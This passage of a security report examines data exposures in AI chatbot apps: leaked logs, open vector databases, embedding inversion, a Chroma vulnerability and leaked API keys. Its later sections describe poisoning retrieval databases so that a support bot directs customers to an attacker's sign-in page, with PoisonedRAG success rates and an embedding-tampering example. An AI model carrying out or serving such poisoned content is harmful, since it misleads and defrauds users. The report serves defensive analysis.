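DeepSeek is a model provider and much larger than the typical wrapper developer. Its logs are still a good guide to what a wrapper's logs might hold, because a wrapper's server also handles API keys, internal addresses and whole conversations.

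Vyro AI, a company based in Pakistan, is closer to the usual wrapper developer, although it claims more than 150 million downloads across its apps. According to Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025), an open Elasticsearch database held 116 gigabytes of logs from Vyro's image generator ImagineArt and its chatbots Chatly and Chatbotx. The logs contained prompts, session tokens and user agents, which are short descriptions of the user's app and device.

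Apps normally send the session token and the user agent in a request's header, the part that comes before the message. Both were in the logs, which suggests that Vyro's software saved whole requests without removing the credentials. A stranger with a working token can read the user's history beyond the leaked prompts, look at their images and spend their credits.

A log of full requests also contains the system prompt. System prompts are often harmless, but they can name internal tools or contain business rules that the developer would rather keep private. If the developer has written a password into the prompt, it will appear in every logged request.

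Logs and buckets can also keep data that users think they have deleted, because clearing the chat history doesn't remove the other copies. Some developers may never write code to delete uploaded files. Codeway's bucket, for example, seems to have held every file from more than two years of use, although some users had surely deleted a picture or stopped using the app in that time.

Users who opt out of data storage can also have their data exposed. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that the Chinese model company MiniMax exposed data from users who had explicitly opted out of retention, and that unidentified parties accessed it.

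### Companion apps and toys

Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, both made by the Hong Kong company Imagime Interactive, offer AI companions for romantic or sexual conversation. In 2025 Cybernews found the Kafka queue that carried their messages open to anyone, with no login. Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025) reports that the leak exposed 43 million messages and over 600,000 images and videos from more than 400,000 users.

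That comes to about 100 messages per user, compared with about 12 at Chat & Ask AI. The count may cover several months or only a few days, but the average person exposed here had still said far more, and on more intimate subjects. heise online's *Intimate conversations with AI chatbots were visible to everyone* explains that the queue also carried links to the photos and videos, so a visitor could see who had sent which picture to which companion, and what the companion replied.

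The queue contained no names or email addresses, but it did contain IP addresses and device identifiers, which a blackmailer could match against data from earlier leaks. It also showed how much users had paid, which would help a blackmailer choose targets. One user had spent $18,000 on in-app currency. According to Malwarebytes, the apps had brought in more than $1 million, and securing a Kafka queue mostly takes changes to its settings, so cost is not a good reason to leave one open.

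OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) describes a toy maker whose web portal let outsiders access the logs until the company fixed it. This appears to be the Bondu case, in which the portal for reading transcripts accepted anyone with a Gmail account. A company that stores conversations for staff or parents to review has to protect the review page as carefully as the database.

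A larger toy case followed in October 2026. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) covers an investigation by The Verge into Eiliko, a small talking robot. The researcher Sammy Azdoufal could access 13 million conversations, or about 190 for each of the 68,000 robots that seemed to be active. The robots were also open to remote takeover in people's homes.

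### How long were the stores open, and did anyone else look?

The table compares the five cases with the most detail.

| Case | Type of store | Amount | Kind of data | Time open | Evidence of access by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302.ai | Azure storage bucket | 17.6 million files | Chats, attachments, images, video, audio | Unknown | Cybernews found none |
| Codeway video app | Google Cloud storage bucket | 8.27 million files | Users' photos and videos, AI output | Unknown; files go back to June 2023 | None reported |
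| DeepSeek | ClickHouse log database | Over 1 million log entries | Chats, API keys, internal details | Unknown; entries go back to 6 January 2025 | None reported |
| Vyro AI | Elasticsearch log database | 116 GB, covering 2–7 days | Prompts, session tokens, device details | At least mid-February to 22 April 2025 | None reported, but search engines for devices had listed it |
| Chattee and GiMe | Kafka message queue | 43 million messages, over 600,000 media files | Intimate chats, media links, payments | At least 28 August to 19 September 2025 | None reported |

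The age of the data doesn't show how long it was public. Codeway's bucket held files from 2023, but the developer might have made it public much later, perhaps by changing one setting. When software regularly overwrites its logs, the exposure can last longer than the period the logs cover. Vyro's database held only a few days of logs at a time, yet it was open for at least nine weeks.

Short retention limits what a visitor can take at once, but it protects much less against repeated visits. Over nine weeks, a program that copied Vyro's database every two days could have collected nearly everything that passed through it, including a steady supply of fresh session tokens.

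The mid-February date for Vyro comes from search engines that catalog internet-connected devices and servers, which had indexed the database long before Cybernews found it. This is better evidence than in the other cases because it doesn't depend on when a researcher looked. For the companion apps, heise online reports that the fault existed from the end of August, but Knutsson writes that Cybernews discovered it on 28 August, so the queue may have been open before then.

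It is unclear when Vyro's exposure ended. According to Daily Security Review's *Popular AI Chatbots Leak Sensitive User Data from Unsecured Server*, Cybernews found the database on 22 April, first disclosed it on 22 July and contacted a national computer emergency team on 28 July. Researchers often do this when a company doesn't respond, so the database may well have stayed open for those three months too.

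Nobody has reported a criminal reading any of these five stores. But a device search engine had listed Vyro's, so anyone searching for open databases could have found it. People who steal data use the same search engines as researchers, so Cybernews was probably not the first to look.

Cybernews found four of the five cases, all but DeepSeek's, and its team looks for services that can be opened without a password. Its searches would miss a log database with a weak password, or one that a former employee can still open. The table therefore can't show how common exposed logs are among AI apps, or which type of store fails most often.

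## What can be taken from, or put into, an exposed vector database?

A company that wants its chatbot to answer from past conversations can copy them from the chat log into a vector database, which finds passages by meaning. Chroma, Weaviate, Milvus and Qdrant are popular choices that a developer can install on a rented server. Unlike a hosted backend, a vector database normally exchanges data only with the developer's own server, so a stranger being able to reach one is usually a mistake in itself.

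### How a support ticket gets in

Suppose a customer of a bookkeeping app writes to its support team: "I can't export my invoices. Log in as dana@example.com with the password Tulip-4471 and you'll see. Also, when does my annual plan renew?"

The company wants its support bot to learn from old tickets, so a program goes through them each night. It splits each ticket into passages, because a search works best on short pieces that cover one subject. It then sends each passage to an embedding model and writes the results to the vector database. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. With only three, Dana's ticket might produce these two records:

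| ID | Embedding | Text | Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 812-a | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | I can't export my invoices. Log in as dana@example.com with the password Tulip-4471 and you'll see. | Customer: Dana; source: support desk; date: 3 March |
| 812-b | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | Also, when does my annual plan renew? | Customer: Dana; source: support desk; date: 3 March |

Months later another customer asks the bot why their invoices won't download. The app gets an embedding of the question, say (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the database compares it with each stored embedding. It multiplies the first numbers together, then the second, then the third, and adds up the results. For the first passage this comes to 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96, and for the second to 0 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.48. (All these embeddings have length 1, so a score of 1 would be a perfect match.)

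The database returns the first passage, and the app pastes its text into the request to the model. A prompt about somebody else's invoices now contains Dana's password. The model may not repeat the password, but the model provider has received it, and any log that records the full request now contains it too.

The text is stored beside the embedding because the model that writes the answer needs the text and can't use the embedding. A developer could keep the text in a separate database and look it up by ID, but that means running two systems, and the popular vector databases can store both text and embeddings.

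Metadata also lets an app filter searches. An example on Chroma's page on PyPI, the catalog from which programmers install Python software, labels one document as coming from Notion and another as coming from Google Docs, so that a search can be limited to either source. A real app might use such labels to limit each customer's searches to their own files. A stranger could use the same labels to see which customer a document belongs to and where the company got it.

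No step in this process looks for passwords, and the bot works equally well with or without them in the database.

### How many are open?

The most detailed count is of Chroma databases. UpGuard (2025) found 1,170 that anyone could reach over the internet in April 2025. Its researchers asked each one for a list of its collections, which are named groups of documents, and then requested the contents. They got data from 406 databases, or 35%. The other 764 refused the request or were empty.

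UpGuard concludes that about a third of the databases allow anonymous access. The true share is probably higher, because UpGuard counts empty databases with no password among those that refused access. These empty databases are still a risk because their owners may add data later.

An earlier search supports this. In November 2024 Trend Micro verified around 240 Chroma servers running openly on the internet and reported that only around 40 of the servers it found required a login. More than 80% had no login, whether or not the 240 include those 40. For Weaviate, Trend Micro found over 70 open servers and a little over 40 that required credentials.

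Some of the rise from 240 to 1,170 servers in five months is likely real growth, but a more thorough search would also produce a larger number, and neither firm describes how it found the servers. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, looked again in 2026, but its report, *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (Tonglet, 2026), gives only the share of servers running certain versions, not the total.

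All these searches cover databases that companies run themselves. Other developers rent a vector database from a company such as Pinecone, which requires an API key. Scans for open servers miss these databases, but their keys can leak. Legit Security's *The Risks Lurking in Publicly Exposed GenAI Development Services* (August 2024) describes a search for servers running Flowise, a tool for building AI apps with little programming. Most required a password, but early versions had a flaw that let outsiders bypass it, and 438 of 959 servers (46%) were still vulnerable. The researchers found a couple of dozen secrets on the vulnerable servers, including Pinecone keys, OpenAI keys and web addresses containing database passwords. A developer can therefore expose a vector database that requires a key by saving the key in an unsecured tool.

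### What is in them?

UpGuard judged that most of the 406 databases belonged to people trying out the software and held little unique data. It used the number of collections as a rough sign of real use. Sixty percent of the databases had more than one collection, 32% had five or more, and the most in any one database was 4,315.

Some of the exposed databases were clearly supplying data to real chatbots. Several held details of apartments and hotels to rent in and around India, which a website would show to any visitor. One held customer-support chat logs and appeared to belong to a company that helps online shops rank higher in search results. The most notable leak involved personal information about Canva Creators, who make designs for the Canva platform.

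The number of databases with something worth stealing is therefore well below 406, though nobody has published a figure. Legit Security, which sells tools for securing software development, searched several vector database products and found around 30 servers with corporate or private data. An engineering services company's server held private email conversations. Another held the personal details and purchases of an industrial equipment company's customers. Others had financial records and job candidates' CVs. Most of the companies Legit Security contacted blocked access.

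These owners are ordinary businesses, and few appear to make wrapper apps. But a wrapper that answers questions about documents uses the same software with the same default settings.

Orca Security reports the most serious contents. Its researchers looked at public servers running Weaviate, Milvus and Chroma and found names with national ID numbers and home addresses, medical records with diagnoses and photographs, cloud access keys, plain-text passwords, and facial recognition records linked to employee profiles.

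One of these databases served a support-ticket system and held tickets much like Dana's. Customers had sent the support team their passwords for other online services to help staff troubleshoot. Orca's researchers used the passwords to log in to customers' accounts on those services, which is further than most researchers go. The Wiz team that found DeepSeek's open log database, for example, only listed what was there. An attacker could have used the support system's database to get into accounts that were otherwise secure.

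Finding secrets scattered through thousands of tickets would be tedious in an ordinary database, but a visitor to a vector database can search for passages about passwords.

Orca writes only of "multiple" exposed databases and doesn't say how many it examined, how many held medical records, or how large the owners were. It also sells a product that detects exposed vector databases and advertises it on the same page. The findings are good evidence of what these databases can contain, but they don't show how often exposed databases contain such data.

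The companies agree that the main cause is default settings that don't require a login. Chroma's documentation says the software requires no login by default and recommends requiring one for any public deployment. Orca explains that several vector databases began as tools for quick experiments on a developer's own machine, where a password would get in the way. When a developer moves the experiment to a rented server with a public address, the settings move with it. MongoDB and Elasticsearch, two older databases, had waves of leaks for the same reason.

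### Can someone recover text from the numbers alone?

An exposed database can reveal text even if it stores only embeddings. A person can't read meaning from a list of numbers, but an embedding must preserve a passage's meaning for search to work, and it also preserves much of the wording. Recovering the text from the numbers is called embedding inversion.

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, trained a model on texts paired with their embeddings, then used it to predict the words behind new embeddings. It recovered 50% to 70% of the words, enough for an intruder to learn the subject and many of the details, but not to reconstruct a readable document.

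Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) got much further in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* by letting the attacker make repeated guesses. The method goes like this:

1. A model reads the stolen embedding and writes a first guess at the text.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the same embedding model that the victim used.
3. Another model compares the two embeddings and rewrites the guess to bring them closer.
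4. The attacker repeats the second and third steps until the guess stops improving.

With this method the researchers exactly recovered 92% of 32-token texts (about 25 words each). They could also recover full names from a set of clinical notes. Longer passages were much harder to recover word for word, and many RAG systems store passages of several hundred tokens.

The attacker needs access to the victim's embedding model, which is rarely an obstacle because many apps use the same few commercial or free models. Earlier attacks also required training a separate inversion model for each embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a method that works on embeddings from different models without new training. It recovers the key information in a text more reliably than its exact words.

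Dana's passage is short enough for these methods to work well, and an attacker would probably learn that a customer couldn't export invoices and had sent a login. But inversion models fill gaps with likely text, and a good password is hard to predict, so the attacker might well recover everything except the password.

For the databases that UpGuard, Orca and Legit Security found, inversion hardly matters. The text was there, and a visitor only had to read it. Inversion becomes a danger when a developer protects the text but treats the embeddings as harmless. Some examples:

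- The developer keeps the documents in a locked database and the embeddings in an open one.
- The developer encrypts the text but leaves the embeddings readable so that the search keeps working.
- A user asks for their data to be deleted, and the company deletes the text but keeps the embeddings.
- A company gives embeddings to a contractor on the grounds that they are anonymous.

Morris and colleagues found that adding a small amount of random noise to each embedding blocked most text recovery and barely affected search quality. Developers can add noise with little effort, but an attacker who knows about it may be able to adapt. Noise doesn't help if the database also stores the original text.

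Face recognition is different because the embeddings themselves are sensitive. A system that recognizes employees compares embeddings, which are numbers computed from their faces, so anyone who obtains them might be able to match a person across systems without recovering a photograph. Employees also cannot change their faces the way they would change a leaked password. Orca does not specify whether the facial recognition records it found contained embeddings, photographs or both.

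### Changing what the chatbot tells people

In most of the cases so far in this report, the worry is that a stranger could read data, but an open vector database usually lets a stranger write data as well. Trend Micro confirmed on its own Chroma installation that it could read the stored documents, and reports that outsiders could also add, change and delete data on the exposed servers.

The application adds the passages the database returns to the model's prompt as reference material, so a person who controls those passages has a good deal of control over the answers. UpGuard built a demonstration in which it uploaded misleading documents, removed correct ones, and replaced others with documents that sent users to sites an attacker could control. UpGuard didn't measure how often the chatbot repeated the false information.

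In the bookkeeping app, an attacker could add a passage telling customers to fix the export problem by signing in again on a page the attacker runs. The next customer to ask about invoices would get this advice from the support bot inside the company's own app. That is much more convincing than a phishing email, and the attacker never has to contact the victim.

Legit Security gives examples of more harmful tampering. A bot that answers questions about software updates could direct customers to malware, and a medical chatbot that draws on patient records could give dangerous advice. Its researchers found patient information in a medical chatbot's database, product documentation, and a real estate agency's property data, all open to this kind of tampering. Trend Micro mentions companies that store internal price lists so that a model can decide what to charge a client, and an attacker could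 lower those prices.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested an attacker who could only add text. For each question they targeted, they added five false passages to a database of millions. One part of each passage resembled the question, so that the search would return the passage, and the other part supported the false answer. The model gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time.

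Five false passages were enough because the test system gave the model only five passages for each question, so the attacker could supply all of them. The size of the database gave little protection, since the true passages never reached the model if the false ones matched the question better.

The attacker in that study knew which questions to target. That is realistic for a support bot, where anyone can guess that customers will ask about refunds and passwords, but less so for a general assistant. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) dropped this requirement by adjusting the wording of passages to match as many questions as possible. Fifty such passages, tuned on one set of questions, appeared in the search results for more than 94% of questions about financial documents or from online forums. This figure measures how often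 a planted passage was retrieved, not whether it changed a model's answer.

Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may be better at detecting when one passage contradicts the others. But the attackers in these studies could only add text. A stranger with full write access can also delete the correct passages, as UpGuard did in its demonstration, leaving no contradiction to detect. The success rate against a real exposed database could be higher than in these studies. None of the firms that searched for open vector databases reports finding one that an attacker had altered.

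If an attacker deletes everything, the bot breaks, and the owner can usually rebuild the database from the original documents. But a few altered passages among thousands are easy to miss. Legit Security points out that an attacker could even edit the embeddings and leave the readable text alone. Suppose the correct instructions for exporting invoices have the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), and an attacker changes it to (0, 0, 1). The score against the customer's question falls from 0.96 to 0. The bot will no longer find the instructions, though an employee reading through the database will still see the correct text.

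### A Chroma flaw that a password did not stop

The exposures described above all happened because owners left a setting off. In May 2026, HiddenLayer published a flaw in Chroma itself, CVE-2026-45829, that also affected owners who had turned the login on.

When an app creates a new collection, it specifies which embedding model Chroma should use. The server fetches that model from Hugging Face, a public site where anyone can upload one. Some models include code that runs when they are loaded. Unusual designs legitimately need this, but it means that loading a stranger's model can run code the stranger wrote.

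Tonglet found that one version of the Chroma server loaded the model named in a request before checking whether the requester had permission to create a collection. An outsider with no account could upload a malicious model, send a request that named it, and have the server run its code. The server would then reject the request for lack of credentials, so the attack would look like a failed request.

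By then the attacker would control the server process. According to Tonglet, that includes access to the stored data, any API keys and other secrets the process can read, and files on the disk. For a wrapper app, those secrets might well include the model provider's key, because a server that computes embeddings often holds one.

The server trusted the requester's choice of model and acted on it before checking who was asking. Moving the permission check earlier would shut out strangers, but a person with an ordinary account could still run code on the server, so Tonglet recommends fixing both errors.

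HiddenLayer used a search engine for internet-connected devices to find Chroma servers and reports that 73% of them ran version 1.0.0 or later, the versions that contain the faulty feature. Based on this, SecurityWeek's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability Can Lead to Server Takeover* claims that roughly 73% of internet-accessible deployments are affected. That overstates the finding, because Chroma comes with two servers, one written in Python and one in Rust, and only the Python one has the flaw. Since version 1.0.0, Chroma's standard start command and ready-made packages have used the Rust server, so quite possibly most of the 73% are unaffected. HiddenLayer doesn't estimate how many run the Python server.

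Chroma has about 13 million downloads a month, but the number of servers is far smaller because an unknown share of those downloads come from automated systems that reinstall the software each time they run.

HiddenLayer first reported the flaw to Chroma's security contact on 17 February 2026. It tried other company addresses a week later and an industry group for sharing security information in March, then tried all of these again in April, along with social media. It published on 18 May and says it never got an answer. According to SecurityWeek, an independent researcher known as Azraelxuemo had reported the same flaw in November 2025 and also described getting no response. Both accounts come from the people who made the reports. SecurityWeek asked Chroma for a statement but had not received one when it published.

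In 2024, Trend Micro noted that Chroma had no catalogued vulnerabilities of its own, and it expected the frequent releases of AI software to limit how long any bug survived. This flaw, however, remained as new versions came out. Tonglet tested up to version 1.5.8, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026) lists 1.5.9 as affected too. GitLab gives the flaw a severity score of 10 out of 10.

GitLab's entry listed no available fix as of mid-June 2026, and OSV, a public catalog of flaws in open-source software, lists none either. OSV's September record for a related Chroma flaw, *PYSEC-2026-3814*, still gives 1.5.9 as the last affected version and names no repaired one. Chroma may have released a fix since then, but none of these records shows one. Until an owner can confirm a fix, the workarounds are to switch to the Rust server or to let only trusted machines connect to the Python one.

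Some people may be running Chroma without knowing it. OSV's results for the flaw include packaged versions of Open WebUI, a self-hosted chat interface. The listing probably means only that the package contains the affected software. An outsider could use the flaw there only if the package runs the Python server and leaves it reachable.

HiddenLayer also found flaws that affect developers who keep several customers' documents on one Chroma server. Chroma calls each customer a tenant and is supposed to keep tenants' data separate. According to HiddenLayer (2026), the built-in permission check restricts which actions a user may take, such as reading or writing, but not whose documents they may act on. Someone with permission to write to one tenant's collections can therefore write to every tenant's. According to a related advisory from HiddenLayer (2026), the server also finds a collection by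 its ID alone, without checking which tenant owns it.

A bookkeeping app with one Chroma server for all its business customers would rely on that check. If it gave each business its own Chroma login, any of them could rewrite what the support bot tells the other businesses' customers.

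## How do AI apps leak their API keys?

Many developers put their API key in an app that anyone can download. An attacker can then reach the key without breaking into a server, as attackers who used the Chroma flaw had to do.

### Why a key inside an app is public

An app that calls the model provider directly has to contain the developer's API key. The user controls the phone the app runs on, so the user can extract the key.

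Encrypting the traffic doesn't prevent this. HTTPS stops other people on the same Wi-Fi network from reading an app's requests. But the phone is one end of the connection, so its owner can set it to trust a computer in the middle that decrypts them. Gao and colleagues used this method to read the requests of the iPhone apps they tested.

Every copy of an app normally contains the same key, so a single user can extract the key used to bill everyone's usage to the developer. The developer can revoke it, but then the app stops working for each customer until they install an update.

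Keys are even easier to find in web pages, because the browser downloads the code and any visitor can read it. Careful developers keep keys out of the code, in separate settings called environment variables, but some web tools copy any setting whose name starts with a certain prefix into the public page. Abbi Labs describes how this happens in AI-built apps. Someone asks the coding tool for an AI feature, and the quickest version that works calls Google's Gemini model straight from the page, with the key in one of these public settings. The key appears to be stored properly, even though visitors can read it.

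Keys stored in an app can give access to more than the developer's AI account. Oversecured, which sells security scanning for mobile apps, looked at AI companion and chatbot apps on Google Play and found a productivity chatbot that contained both an OpenAI key and a private key to the developer's Google Cloud account. The OpenAI key lets a stranger run models at the developer's expense. The Google Cloud key gave access to a project called "invoice_maker", which Oversecured takes to be the developer's billing system. If the developer keeps users' conversations in the same project, the key might expose those too, though Oversecured did not show this.

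Another companion app had a flaw, unrelated to keys, that let any other app on the same phone insert code into its chat screen. The inserted code could read the conversation, add fake messages or ask for personal details. Oversecured hasn't named the apps because their developers haven't fixed the flaws. These individual cases can't show how common such mistakes are.

### Why moving the key to a server may not be enough

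The standard advice is to keep the key on a server. Google tells developers to treat a Gemini key like a password and to make calls from a server. The app sends the user's message to the developer's server, which adds the key and forwards the request to the provider. The key never reaches the phone, so the developer can replace it without updating the app.

The developer now pays for every request the server accepts. If the server doesn't check who sent a request, a stranger can copy the server's address from the app's traffic and send their own prompts without ever learning the key.

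Gao and colleagues describe a small chat app in which each request from the phone specified the OpenAI model, the system prompt and the maximum length of the reply. The researchers sent a request with no login or access token, and the server returned a 168-token answer, which OpenAI billed to the developer. A stranger could presumably have changed the model and the maximum length. Ninety days after the researchers told the developer, the server still answered requests from anyone.

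A server can check the sender by issuing a session token at login and refusing requests without a valid one. This works less well in apps without accounts. Many of these get a token automatically for each new installation, so anyone who downloads the app has one. The server can use the token to identify which installation sent a request, but not to keep anyone out. To control costs, the developer also has to limit API spending per token.

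### The iPhone study

Gao and colleagues measured how often these mistakes occur. In October 2025 they searched the US App Store for names of AI models and phrases such as "AI chatbot", and found 5,619 different apps. Because a person has to test each app on an iPhone, they drew a random sample of 1,092, which six students tested.

The students dropped the 318 apps behind paywalls and other barriers, 222 in which they found no AI features, and 108 that would not download or start. That left 444 apps.

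The researchers' software searched the recorded traffic for known types of API key and for replies that resembled a model's output. It then resent the requests and got a working answer for 282 of the 444 apps (64%).

| What protected the model | Apps | What someone with a copied request can do | Still worked 90 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the app sent the provider's API key | 54 | Run models directly on the developer's account | At most 5 |
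| A server that asked for no credential | 92 | Send prompts through the developer's server | 31 |
| A server that asked for a session token | 136 | Send prompts through the server until the token expires | 30 |

Of the 54 exposed API keys, 42 were for OpenAI and 7 for Gemini. In 28 of those 54 apps the same request also contained the system prompt. (The paper gives the share as 47%, apparently by dividing by the 60 apps that contacted a provider directly. Out of 54, it is 52%.)

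### Does 64% of AI apps leaking credentials hold up?

The 64% depends heavily on the 136 apps with session tokens, and it is doubtful that most of these leaked anything. Almost every online service gives a logged-in user a session token. The researchers could see their own tokens only because they had set up their phones to reveal them, and a stranger elsewhere could not have seen them.

The test showed that a user can send prompts to the developer's server without going through the app's interface. That could become expensive if the token lasts for years or the server sets no limit on its use. But the researchers sent only one request per app, so the test doesn't show whether the servers would have blocked repeated requests.

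Without the session tokens, 146 apps remain, or 33% of the 444. An earlier, smaller study by the same team found a similar share. *Your Key is Mine* (Gao, Wang and Zhang) tested 203 iPhone apps that used a language model and found leaks in 52 (26%). Of these, 34 asked for no login and 18 sent an embedded key. The earlier study did not count session tokens, and including them accounts for most of the rise from 26% to 64%.

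A fair estimate might add back the 30 apps whose tokens still worked after three months. That gives 176 apps, or about 40%, with flaws in how they protected access to the model. This could still be a little high, because some of the 92 servers may deliberately let anyone ask a few free questions a day, and those would also have answered the researchers' single request.

The students excluded apps whose AI features couldn't be tried for free. Those apps probably have to check who has paid, so the ones that remained are likely to be less protected. On the other hand, some of the 85 apps whose traffic the researchers couldn't read may well have leaked keys too.

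The paper lists 421 apps as possible leakers and 85 as unreadable, which adds up to more than the 444 it tested. This inconsistency doesn't affect the count of 282 leaking apps, because each of those returned a working answer. The paper also reports leak rates by type of app, and the highest is 47%, for health and fitness. That is below the overall rate of 64% among the tested apps, so the category rates must be shares of the 1,092 apps in the original sample. By that measure the overall rate is 26%, which the paper also reports in one place.

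None of the 5 finance apps or 10 medical apps leaked an API key. Gao and colleagues suggest that stricter regulation may explain this, but 15 apps are too few to tell.

Most of the 282 apps were obscure, with a median of 16 user ratings. The mean was 12,851, but one app with more than 2.3 million ratings accounts for nearly two thirds of all the ratings. But 15% of the apps had more than 1,000 ratings, so the problem affects more than hobby projects.

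### Apps that hide their traffic

Of the 444 tested apps, 143 resisted attempts to read their traffic. The most common method was to ignore the phone's proxy setting, which normally tells apps to send their traffic through another computer. This was weak protection on its own, and the researchers got past it in 48 of 59 apps by sending all of the phone's traffic through a VPN.

Apps that combined several methods did much better, and the researchers got credentials from only 3 of the 43. Most apps in this group added their own encryption on top of HTTPS, or used a different type of connection that the software couldn't replay.

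Gao and colleagues recommend such layers to developers. The layers make an attack harder, but a server with no login check is still open to anyone who works out what to send it. An attacker can also spend more time on one popular app than the researchers could spend on each of the 444 in their study.

### Did the developers fix it?

The researchers wrote to the developers of all 282 apps and resent the recorded requests 90 days later. According to the paper's abstract, 28% of the apps had fixed the problem and 72% "remained exploitable". The 72% is simply everything outside the 28%, and most of it is unknown. The retest itself gave these results:

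- 66 apps (23%) still returned a working answer.
- 78 (28%) refused the request.
- 83 (29%) had a server that no longer responded.
- 46 (16%) returned some other server error.
- 9 (3%) replied that the sender had reached a usage limit.

Only the first group certainly remained exploitable. Some developers may have taken their servers down because of the warning, but small apps also shut down for other reasons. Another 66 apps' servers were already down when the researchers first tried to replay the apps' requests, before they had warned anyone.

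The 28% is doubtful as well. Of the 78 apps that refused the request, 51 had used session tokens. The researchers replayed the old tokens, and a token designed to last an hour will fail after 90 days even if the developer ignored the email. The other 27 are better evidence, because 15 developers had revoked an exposed API key and 12 had added a login check to their server. However, the researchers only replayed old requests and did not test the current versions of these apps, which could leak again if they contain a new key.

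Of the 146 apps that had been fully open, developers closed the hole in 27 and left it open in 36. The outcome for the other 83 (57%) is unclear.

At most 5 of the 54 exposed API keys still worked, compared with 31 of the 92 unprotected servers. A developer can revoke a key in a minute on the provider's website, while adding a login check requires new code in both the server and the app.

The 30 session tokens that survived three months had several different faults. Thirteen were fixed strings with no expiry at all, and five more were JWTs without an expiry date. Six had an expiry date at least 100 days away, including one in an app with more than 100,000 ratings that would have lasted a hundred years. In five cases the token had expired but the server accepted it anyway. One of these apps issued tokens for an hour, which is good practice, and its server still accepted one 128 days after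 it had run out. (The last of the 30 was an ordinary short-lived token.)

### How Google's public keys became Gemini keys

Some developers published a key because Google had told them to. A website that shows a Google map has to include a key so that Google knows whom to bill. Google told developers in its Maps instructions to paste the key into the page, and stated in its Firebase security checklist that these keys are not secrets. This was reasonable for about a decade, because the key identified a project and gave access to little of value.

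Google then used the same kind of key for Gemini, where it acts as a password. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, explains how a harmless key became a dangerous one:

1. A developer creates a key for a map and puts it on a public page, as instructed.
2. Years later, a colleague turns on Gemini in the same Google project, perhaps to try out an idea.
3. Unless someone has limited the key to particular services, it now works for Gemini too. Google sent no warning.

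Keys were unlimited by default. Anyone who copied one from the page could run Gemini at the owner's expense and read files the project had stored with Gemini. Some bills reached tens of thousands of dollars within days. Google lets owners restrict a key to requests from their own website, but a script can fake the label in the request that this check relies on.

Wrapper apps built on Firebase are particularly likely to have this problem, because the phone app has to contain a Google key and the developer has a good reason to turn on Gemini. According to Abbi Labs, Firebase now limits the keys it creates automatically to Firebase services. The risk is greater with older keys, and with apps where a coding tool has reused the Firebase key for Gemini.

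Three security companies have counted such keys, with very different results.

| Who counted | Where they looked | Google keys found | Did they test the keys on Gemini? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truffle Security | A public archive of web pages, November 2025 | 2,863 that worked | Yes |
| Quokka | 250,000 mobile apps | Over 35,000, in 39.5% of the apps | No |
| CloudSEK | The 10,000 most-installed Android apps | 32 that worked, in 22 apps | Yes |

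Leon did the first count at Truffle Security, which sells software for finding leaked secrets. The affected sites included those of major financial institutions, security companies, recruiting firms and Google itself. Leon gives no full breakdown of the sites' owners, so it's unclear from the count how many were small AI developers.

Quokka sells security testing for mobile apps, and the title of its report, *Hundreds of Thousands of Mobile Apps May Now Be Exposing AI Access*, goes well beyond the evidence. Just under 100,000 apps contained a Google key, and most of those keys probably can't reach Gemini, because a key can do so only if someone has turned Gemini on in the same project.

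CloudSEK, which runs a search engine for flaws in mobile apps, did check and found that 22 of the top 10,000 apps were affected, or 0.22%. At that rate, about 550 of Quokka's 250,000 apps would be affected. This is a rough estimate, since less popular apps may differ, but it is probably much closer to the true number than hundreds of thousands.

The 22 apps CloudSEK reported on had more than 500 million installations in total, but that doesn't mean 500 million people had their data exposed. SecurityWeek points out that the keys give access to the developer's Gemini account and whatever is stored there. When CloudSEK checked, it found no stored data for 31 of the 32 keys.

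The exception was ELSA Speak, an app for practicing spoken English with more than 10 million installations. Its key gave access to a list of audio files, with links to them and an indication that there were more. CloudSEK believes they are recordings that users made for pronunciation feedback. This seems very likely, though CloudSEK describes only the list and not the audio itself.

### Google's response

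Leon reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later Google replied that the keys were working as intended. He then sent examples from Google's own websites, including a key that had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini service existed. On 2 December Google reclassified the report as a bug and asked for the full list of 2,863 keys, which it began blocking from Gemini. The findings became public on 26 February 2026, according to PPC Land.

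Google fixed the problem in steps. On 7 May it began blocking unrestricted keys that had not been used for a long time. Since 28 May, new keys from Google's AI Studio have been a different type that works only for Gemini by default. According to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), Gemini stopped accepting unrestricted keys on 19 June, so old Maps keys no longer silently gain access to it.

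Google also planned to reject every key of the old type by September 2026. The guide that Abbi Labs updated on 29 November mentions only the ban on unrestricted keys, so Google may be late in rejecting the rest.

The new keys are still exposed if a developer puts them in a phone app, although Google says it can now stop leaked keys faster once it detects them. A more promising change came in October. Firerun's *Google AI Studio Now Wires App Check Into Android Gemini Apps* (2026) reports that Android apps made in AI Studio now call Gemini with no key in their code. Instead, a service called App Check verifies that each request comes from the genuine app. That should stop most outsiders from sending requests with a script, but it doesn't stop a genuine user from sending ten thousand prompts.

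### Keys in public code and training data

Developers also leak keys by publishing code on sites such as GitHub, which keep every earlier version of a file. If someone uploads a key by accident and later deletes it, the key stays in the earlier versions. Gao and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Meli and colleagues, which found that GitHub users leaked thousands of secrets a day and that most were still there after a warning.

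Public text also ends up in datasets for training AI models, and those datasets get copied. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey (2026) describes how Truffle Security scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face, a total of 187 million files. The scan found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets.

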